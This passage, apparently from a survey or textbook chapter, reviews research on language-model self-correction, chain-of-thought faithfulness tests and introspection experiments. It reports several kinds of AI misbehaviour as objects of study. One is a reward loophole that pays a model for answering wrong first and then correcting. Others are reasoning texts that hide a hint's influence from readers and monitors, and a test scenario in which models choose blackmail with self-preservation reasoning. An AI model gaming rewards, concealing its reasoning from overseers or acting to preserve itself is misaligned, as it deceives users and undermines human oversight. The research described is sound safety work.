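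Training a model on examples of corrections can fail in two ways. In *distribution shift*, the model learns to correct the mistakes in the training examples, but its own mistakes change as it learns, and it gets worse at correcting those. In *behaviour collapse*, the model learns to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which a correct first answer stayed correct, one version of the model stopped correcting anything.

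Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also collapsed. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The reward does not favour self-correction, even though only self-correction would help with new problems where the first answer is wrong.

SCoRe has two stages. Let y₁ be the first answer and y₂ the second, and let r(y) be 1 if answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong.

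**Stage 1** rewards only the second answer, and penalises any change in how the model gives its first:

maximise r(y₂) − β · KL[ new first answers ‖ original first answers ]

The KL term measures the difference between distributions, as it does in Dreamer's loss. Because the first answers stay as flawed as they were, the model can raise its reward only by improving on them.

**Stage 2** rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

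maximise r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α [ r(y₂) − r(y₁) ]

A smaller KL penalty keeps the model from drifting too far. With α = 2, for example, the rewards before that penalty are:

| First answer → second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus makes spoiling expensive. It also has a loophole, because a model that can solve a problem would earn more by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. Kumar and colleagues' results show no sign of this on mathematics, where the first answers were equally accurate with and without the bonus:

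| Training | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on one answer | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without stage 1 | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Training improved self-correction mostly by making the model change fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. On the 500 test problems, the trained model fixed 29 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones. The model is weak by current standards, but the experiment still shows that a reward for the final answer alone may not produce self-correction.

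### Reflection that nobody rewarded directly

A few months later, a Chinese laboratory reported that reflection could appear without any special reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its reward has only two parts, with equal weight:

reward = accuracy of the final answer + correct format

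The format part requires the model to mark where its reasoning begins and ends. Neither part depends on what the reasoning says. For each question, the model writes 16 responses, and the training compares each one's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. Those four each get A = +1.73, and the other twelve each get −0.58. Training then makes text like the four correct responses more likely and text like the other twelve less likely.

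R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches. At one point its use of "wait" rose suddenly. In a passage the researchers call an "aha moment", the model stops partway through some algebra, writes that it has noticed something, and starts again from the original equation.

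These results show that training can increase reflective text, but not that the reflection caused the gain in accuracy. The value A_i applies to the whole response, so if a model finds the right answer and then writes three paragraphs confirming it, training encourages those paragraphs as much as the reasoning that found the answer. Reflection could therefore become more common because it corrects errors, or only because it appears in responses that are correct anyway.

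### Whether the reflections change the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 chains of thought per model on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each place where a chain of thought reached a possible answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted everything between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

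Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer. For most models, under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total length but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues then ran training experiments to test what reflections contribute to learning. They took chains of thought that reached the right answer more than six times and made six versions, cut off after each of the first six times. They trained two small models on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

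The next experiment varied how many of the training examples contained a successful correction, from none to all. This made no consistent difference to accuracy or to how often the models fixed their own mistakes. One model went from a wrong answer to a right one 5.0% of the time when no training examples contained a successful correction, and 5.3% of the time when all of them did.

Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. After this training, two models' first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1. So reflective text seems to be useful training material, perhaps because it shows several ways to solve a problem, but it doesn't teach these models to correct themselves.

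### When a confirmation is useful

A good checker should confirm right answers, so a model with 90% accuracy should confirm most of its answers. The harm comes from confirming wrong answers, and the overall confirmation rate doesn't separate these from the right ones.

The small share of corrections also looks larger when compared with the number of errors available to correct. Kang and colleagues had one model, Qwen3-8B, stop thinking as soon as a detector found its first answer. This shortened its output by 30% but lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of answers were wrong at that point, so further thinking fixed, on net, about one wrong answer in five. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model too early, which would exaggerate the benefit of further thinking. On the hardest set of problems, stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

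Whether that justifies the extra text depends on the cost of a mistake, as it did for the delivery robot's check for fallen trees.

Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection also leaves out the most interesting cases. R1-Zero's "aha moment" came before it had reached any answer, so their method would count it as part of the first try. A model that notices a bad step and backs up may produce a better first answer. *FoE* (2026), which claims in its subtitle that the first solution is the best in large reasoning models, uses a broader definition that covers any passage where a model explicitly checks or doubts itself. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which argues that models overuse checking, likewise counts any step that evaluates the model's own reasoning. Reflection could therefore be useless after an answer and still help during a derivation.

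Some confirmations may also be performed, since probes can sometimes find a model's answer before the text states it.

### Repeating the same failure

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, a task that has strict rules but, unlike a mathematics problem, many acceptable answers. The models had to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' items also had to invite a quick wrong answer, and they could not be copied from the existing tests.

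Each model wrote four items. Three language models graded them, and an item failed if any grader found that it broke a rule. The program then told the model which items had failed and asked it to explain why, write advice for itself, and then replace the failed items. The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%.

This was not intrinsic self-correction, because the graders identified the failures and the model replaced only those, so it could not make a valid item invalid. Even so, of the 567 replacements that also failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as before. This often-quoted figure excludes the replacements that succeeded. Repeated failures made up about 61% of all replacements.

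Some repetition is likely by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that random draws from the same mix of failures would have matched 75% of the time. The models repeated themselves about 11 percentage points more often than that. The grading was also imperfect, since human raters agreed only moderately with the language models' grades.

Models that were just given another try did about as well as models that first wrote themselves keywords or step-by-step instructions. Only a written explanation of the error helped more, by roughly one item. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a second chance. In one case, o4-mini wrongly reasoned that a riddle about lily pads wasn't part of the test. When told that the item had failed, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

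### Finding the step that went wrong

A second try helps much more if the model knows where the first one failed. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) treats reflection as a diagnosis that identifies the first invalid step. Suppose a proof has ten steps with two options at each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations works. Blind guessing could take 1,024 attempts. If every failure reveals the first wrong step, the model can keep the steps before it and switch that one, so it needs at most 11 attempts. The model must be able to recheck the steps it has kept as well as the new ones, because otherwise it could repeatedly restart from a point that is already wrong.

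A diagnosis of an error has to be fairly reliable to help a model correct it, and models' own diagnoses often aren't. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. Many of the corrections must therefore have come from solving the problem again without noticing the mistake. When the researchers gave the model its own guess about where the error was, it corrected only 12.8%, possibly because a wrong guess kept it on its earlier line of reasoning.

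*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly repeated their earlier reasoning when they checked an answer. They would notice a contradiction and start over without working out its cause. Explicitly prompting for richer reflection could fix some failed corrections, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the richer reflection helped.

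### What makes correction work

Outside feedback helps most by showing the model when to leave an answer alone. *Self-Refine* gained almost nothing on mathematics by itself, but more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. A failed software test is even more useful because the error message also gives information about the cause. Huang and colleagues recommend using such tests, search engines and calculators wherever they are available.

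An imperfect *verifier*, a program or model that judges answers, can be enough. Take the model with 700 right answers out of 1,000 that fixes 10% and spoils 5%. Suppose a verifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and the model revises only those. If its rates stay the same, the net gain is

240 × 0.10 − 70 × 0.05 = 24 − 3.5 = 20.5

so a loss of 5 answers becomes a gain of about 20. The rates might not stay the same, because the right answers that a verifier wrongly flags may be the ones the model is also most likely to spoil.

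Without a verifier, a system can try to predict from the first answer whether revision will help. Zhang trained small classifiers to make this prediction, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and selective revision produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the records don't establish that the test data were fully separate from the training data.

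Correction can also work together with voting. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of generating 32 solutions per problem with their trained model. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote using 16 independent solutions, each followed by one correction, raised it by 10.5 points.

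## Testing whether written reflection matches the model's computation

A reasoning model that confirms its first answer three times may be checking it, or it may be writing text that only looks like a check. The final answer is the same in both cases, so accuracy scores can't distinguish them. Researchers use four main tests: they add something to the prompt that influences the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it, corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, resample single sentences, or read the answer from the model's activations before the text states it. Papers often report the results of all four as "faithfulness", although the tests measure different things.

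### Planting a hint

The hint test checks whether a chain of thought reports a cause that the researchers control:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose text acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

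*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who biased models in 2023, for example by giving them sample questions whose right answer was always (A). The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations gave other reasons for the biased answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

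Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, the newest from early 2026, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint for 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. This is weak evidence that the model changed, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

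The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young scored the same chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search came first, and three other language models judged the texts without a match:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
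| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A keyword search counts any mention of a professor, even if the model then gives a different reason for its answer. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable. Rates also depend on which text a study checks. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a user who saw only its final answers would not have learned about the hints.

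Some of the switches may also be accidental. If a model changes its answer on 9% of repeat runs without any hint, and spreads those changes evenly over the other three options, it will land on the hinted option 3% of the time by chance. Hints changed 29% of answers in Young's study, so at that rate about one switch in ten would have had nothing to do with the hint, and it would have been accurate to leave the hint out of the written reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and hints that point to wrong answers. A model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer to an open-ended question by chance.

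Even when a hint changed the model's answer, a chain of thought that omits the hint can still have helped cause that answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the hint test on three small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then replaced each failed text with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the model had been using the text even though it omitted the hint.

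They also argue that many omissions are a matter of brevity, since a short text can't list every influence. To test this, they sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of the n samples that followed the hint mention it, that chance is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, one model reached almost 90%, though the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, extra samples made little difference.

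Faithful@16 can be high even when most chains of thought don't mention the hint. If only 4 of 32 samples mention it, faithful@16 is already 95%, but someone who reads one chain of thought will find no mention of the hint seven times out of eight. The result shows that these models can often put the professor's influence into words, but not that a single chain of thought is a dependable record of that influence.

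### Damaging the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested influence instead. They worked with a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model, now long outdated, and changed its reasoning in four ways:

- **Truncate.** Cut the text off after each sentence and make the model answer at once.
- **Corrupt.** Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
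- **Replace with filler.** Swap the text for a row of dots, to see whether extra computing time alone helps.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the text, to see whether the exact wording carries hidden information.

In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. Its answer therefore depended on the written calculation.

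The effect varied greatly with the task. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Mixed exams (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
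| Easy science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the logic questions, the written reasoning changed many answers but did not improve overall accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with dots brought no gain on any task, and paraphrasing it left accuracy about the same. Where the reasoning helped, the benefit therefore seems to have come from its readable content. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning less often than a 13-billion-parameter model did, probably because it could answer more of the questions directly.

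An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If cutting the reflection short doesn't change the answer, the model didn't need the rest of the text to reach it, but the rest could still be a real check that found no errors. Planting a mistake in the reflection is a better test of checking, because there is then an error to find. But if the answer still doesn't change, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake. Researchers have to read what the model writes after the mistake to find out which.

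Truncation tests can also measure little more than whether the model copies an answer already in the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cut short the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on AIME problems. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the text kept, the model got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right. The kept text already stated the correct answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. Shuffling the sentences of finished texts changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points on any model or benchmark, because the model only had to find the sentence with the answer. A test on a finished text should therefore first remove every statement of the answer.

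### Resampling one sentence at a time

Forcing an early answer can also make the most important steps look useless. Suppose a model writes "I should check the leading digit" and finds its mistake ten sentences later. If researchers force an answer right after the quoted sentence, the model still gives the wrong one, so the sentence seems to have had no effect.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish instead. For each sentence, they keep everything before it and then generate 100 complete continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. They discard replacements that mean nearly the same thing, and compare the final answers:

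importance = KL[ answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence ]

Suppose the model gets the right answer 80% of the time with the original sentence and 50% of the time with a different sentence in its place. If we count only whether each answer is right or wrong, the original sentence's importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the two rates were equal, its importance would be zero.

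They applied this to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, on mathematics problems that it solved about half the time. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, mattered more than sentences that did calculations. Forced answers had given the opposite ranking. Once the model has chosen a plan, it usually does the same calculations, so resampling one changes little. This is good evidence that some written reflection steers a model on problems at the edge of its ability. The method needs a lot of computation. The chains of thought averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations at each sentence takes about 14,000 continuations per chain.

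A model may also bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, so *Thought Branches* resamples repeatedly until the idea stops returning. It tested this method in a scenario where four models could blackmail a company employee. Some of their reasoning contained sentences that sound like the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The self-preservation sentences were therefore poor explanations of the choice, although the experiment can't rule out a similar motive that the models never wrote down.

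The same work also shows why handwritten edits can mislead. Inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had little effect on the final decision when they came from a person, another model, or the same model in a different context. When the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the desired meaning, the rate of blackmail fell by up to 100%. An edit may therefore fail only because the model was unlikely to write the inserted sentence in that context.

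Resampling can also trace the influence of a hint that the chain of thought never mentions. The researchers copied the first few sentences of a chain of thought produced with the hint into a prompt without it, and let the model finish 100 times. Across 40 questions, the model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, usually with no sudden jump. The hint also made the word "Wait" 30% less frequent, so it influenced the reflection itself by making the model less likely to reconsider.

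### Reading the answer from activations

None of these tests shows when the model could first have given its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, a study from March 2026, looked for cases in which a model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has harder, graduate-level science questions. At each point in a chain of thought, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

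- An **attention probe** reads the activations for all the text so far.
- A **forced answer** makes the model stop and choose an option.
- A **text reader**, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the written reasoning and names the option that the model seems to have settled on, or none.

An ordinary probe reads the activations at one position. An attention probe learns which positions to rely on. In simplified form, it computes

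prediction = softmax( W Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ ),  with wᵢ proportional to exp(q · hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the activation at position i, and training sets W and q. Softmax turns the result into four probabilities that sum to 1. Averaged over all positions, the attention probe predicted R1's final answers on MMLU with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for an ordinary probe. The same type of probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the probe wasn't solving the questions by itself.

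On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three improved gradually. To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose:

performativity = | slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the reader's accuracy |

They averaged this over steps of 5% of the text. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole text and the reader's from 0.40 to 0.92, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.52, and the result is 0.42. In the second column, forced answers take the place of the probe:

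| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The measure compares slopes, so it misses a constant gap. If the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the reader throughout, the score would be zero, even though the text would leave out a lot. The paper reports that the probe and forced answers were still ahead of the reader on GPQA-Diamond, so R1's 0.012 means that the gap hardly changed, not that there was none. The reader was also told to name no option when in doubt, while the probe always had to pick one, which lowers the reader's early scores. The same rules applied to both sets of questions, though, so they can't easily explain why the results differ so much.

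One MMLU question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, and its confidence didn't change while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. When R1 noted the version, the answer in its text and the probe's prediction changed together.

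Larger models tended to be more performative on MMLU. The final answer became readable later in distilled versions of R1 (smaller models trained to imitate it, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters) than in the full 671-billion-parameter model. This fits the 2023 finding that a more capable model relies less on its written reasoning for the same questions.

The probe can also signal when a model can stop reasoning. The paper reports that stopping early cuts up to 80% of the text on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The reduction depends on the confidence required. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU cut 68% of the text and kept 97% of its accuracy, while stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond cut 50% and also kept 97%. These results agree with Kang and colleagues' finding, reached by a different method, that most written reflection after a first answer leaves that answer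 unchanged.

### Whether backtracking tracks a change of mind

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether expressions such as "wait" reflect real uncertainty. They had Gemini mark each step where a model backtracked, had a sudden insight or reconsidered. They then compared responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout with the rest. R1 produced 0.020 such turning points per step in the confident responses and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

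R1's turning points were roughly twice as common per step when the model was unsure, which suggests that they often reflect uncertainty. But many still appeared in responses where the probe's confidence stayed steady, so the abstract's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong. The paper's rates imply that about 85% of the turning points came in the less confident responses, which also contained about 72% of all the steps.

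The evidence is weaker still for single steps. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence and checked whether the model reconsidered in the next ten steps. R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump as otherwise on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points sometimes came before the jumps. The pattern also changed with the window length and jump size. A "wait" in the text is therefore a reason to suspect uncertainty somewhere in the response, but it doesn't show that the model changed its mind at that point.

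### A readable answer may not be a settled one

A probe can predict a decision before the system has made it. Suppose the delivery robot's planner always chooses the long route on icy days. A probe that detects ice can predict the route before the planner has compared any routes, but news of a closed road could still change the planner's choice. Similarly, an accurate early probe shows that the activations contain information about the model's eventual answer. To show that the model has settled on an answer, researchers must also give it a reason to change that answer and see whether it does.

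A probe may also be detecting the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles in which a model weighs several candidates before choosing one. They trained two probes on the model's activations just before it named a wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the model's final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, against 18.6% for guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The final answer became predictable only as the model was about to write it. In the model's conclusion, the probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens (words or pieces of words) before the answer, but was 86% accurate one token before.

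The researchers then copied activations from just before one candidate to just before another. This changed the next candidate named in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they copied nothing. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that a strong signal for a candidate can have little to do with the final answer.

On MMLU, Han and colleagues found the reverse. With an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, they could predict Qwen3-8B's final answer much better than the next option it would mention, even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12%, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. This supports the finding that answers to such questions can be read early. The model, task, probe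 and positions all differed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

The timing of a probe also limits what it can show. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations taken after the reasoning may contain a copy of the explanation the model has just written. Finding the stated reason there doesn't show that it was present beforehand. To test that, researchers need to read the activations before the reasoning starts.

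### Why hard tasks push the computation into the text

A single pass through a language model has a fixed depth, so a long search has to go through written steps, as Nwadike and colleagues point out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

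He and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem about accuracy. They call the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach on a task its *ceiling*. If someone replaces a model's reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots, then

accuracy without the reasoning ≤ ceiling

and the model loses at least the difference between its normal accuracy and the ceiling. This holds however the model was trained.

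The main test is to follow a series of rotations of an object that has 60 possible orientations. As the series gets longer, no fixed-depth computation can do much better than guessing the final orientation, which is right 1.7% of the time. Small networks that wrote down the orientation after each rotation always got it right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers erased that text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks trained without written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

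Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics, but erasing the text still lowered accuracy sharply. Four open models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one. The models' answers to problems like these must therefore depend on the written reasoning.

The argument has limits. The theorem requires the text to carry information but doesn't require it to be readable by people, so a model could in principle use a private code. Which problems count as hard also depends on the model, since a deeper network can do more in a single pass. After erasure, the largest of the four models still solved 33% of MATH-500, and the weakest solved 13%.

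More importantly, only computations with many dependent steps have to appear in the text. A model needs very little computation to favour the answer that a professor suggested. It might therefore write out every line of a difficult proof and still never mention that the hint decided which result it tried to prove. This is how a chain of thought can be necessary and informative while leaving out a cause, and it is why a monitor can rely on the text more for following a long calculation than for detecting a bias. (Training that penalises what a model writes can make such omissions more common.)

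### A protocol that combines two tests

The hint test measures whether the text reports a cause, and swapping the reasoning measures whether the answer depends on the text. Testers can run both on the same questions:

1. **Choose the questions.** Use open-ended questions that the model answers correctly in at least 18 of 20 runs. Include some that it can answer without any reasoning and some that it can't.
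2. **Add a hint.** Point to a specific wrong answer and run each question 20 more times. Keep the questions where the hinted answer becomes much more common.
3. **Read the text.** In each run that gave the hinted answer, check whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason, not just whether it mentions the hint. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.
4. **Swap the reasoning.** Leave the hint in the question, but replace the model's reasoning with reasoning that it wrote for the same question without the hint. Cut both versions off before they first favour an answer, then force the model to answer.

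Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 70% of the time with the hint and its hinted reasoning, 20% with the hint and the unhinted reasoning, and 5% with neither the hint nor the hinted reasoning. The hint's full effect is 65 points. Swapping the reasoning removes 50 of them, so about three-quarters of the effect depends on the written reasoning, and the other 15 points bypass it. As a control, the hinted reasoning should still produce the hinted answer after the cut. If it doesn't, the cut has removed too much, and the swap can't be interpreted.

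| Does the text give the hint as a reason? | Does the swap restore the original answer? | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The text reports this cause and helps to produce the answer. For this hint, the reflection is faithful. |
| Yes | No | The report is accurate, but the answer doesn't depend on it, like the printout of the model-free robot. People can learn from the text but can't rely on editing it to change the answer. |
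| No | Yes | The text produces the answer but leaves out what biased it. People can check the argument for errors, but won't learn about the hint from it. |
| No | No | The text neither reports the cause nor carries its effect. For this decision, the reflection is performed. |

Testers should check the two "no" answers before relying on them. If the text leaves the hint out, they should sample more chains of thought, because the model may mention it in some of them. If the swap fails to restore the answer, they should try several versions of the borrowed reasoning, because the first may have fitted badly.

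Testers should also compare easy questions with hard ones. If the written reflection is just for show only on questions that the model can answer without reasoning, the text may still be useful for following its work on harder problems. If the reflection is also for show on questions where erasing the text sharply lowers the model's accuracy, the hint is bypassing reasoning that the model otherwise needs, and testers should look for the hint's influence in the activations.

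## Testing whether a model can report its own internal states

Researchers could skip much of the work with hints and probes if they could ask a model what is happening inside it and trust the answer. A model will nearly always give an answer that sounds right. Its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so it can write that it leaned towards one option and then reconsidered, whether or not its activations did anything similar. A report counts as *introspection* only if the model has access to the internal state that doesn't run through its visible outputs.

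A system that acts on judgements about itself needs this stricter kind of report. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes prints "my battery estimate is unreliable". If it prints this as often when the estimate is good as when it is bad, turning back each time would work no better than turning back at random.

### Four criteria for a self-report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for introspective awareness. Suppose someone asks the model-free robot how it rates the short route, and it answers "−4".

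- **Accuracy.** The stored value really is −4.
- **Grounding.** The answer depends on that value, so if an engineer changed it to −9, the answer would change too. A language model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but the report is ungrounded if the model is only repeating what it learned in training.
- **Internality.** The dependence doesn't run through the robot's behaviour. A robot that set off down the short route and inferred its preference from that would fail.
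- **Metacognitive representation.** The answer comes from an internal record about the state, and not straight from the state itself.

Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with an example in which someone pushes a model's activations towards the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may write "I am thinking about" and then "love", because that is now the most likely next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model could produce it without having registered the state beforehand. Lindsey doesn't demonstrate directly that a model registers its state in this way. The main experiment tests for it indirectly by asking whether the model notices anything unusual, which the model can't answer just by writing "love".

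### Injecting a concept

The experiment is called *concept injection*:

1. Record the activations at one layer when the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference, v, stands for "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. While it answers, add the pattern to its activations h at that layer, with a strength α:

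   h ← h + αv

4. Ask the same question without adding anything.
5. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought, does so before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

The order in step 5 matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right word about 20% of the time, and other Claude models did so less often. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% somewhat overstates typical performance because it comes from the best layer and strength that Lindsey found. Still, a model that guessed would have reported thoughts when nothing was injected and would rarely have named the right word.

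Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran the test on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, with 500 concepts:

| Model | Reports an injection | Reports and names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma, weaker injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma, stronger injection | 39% | – | 0% |
| Gemma before post-training | 40–42% | – | 42.3% |
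| Gemma without its refusal direction, weaker injection | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

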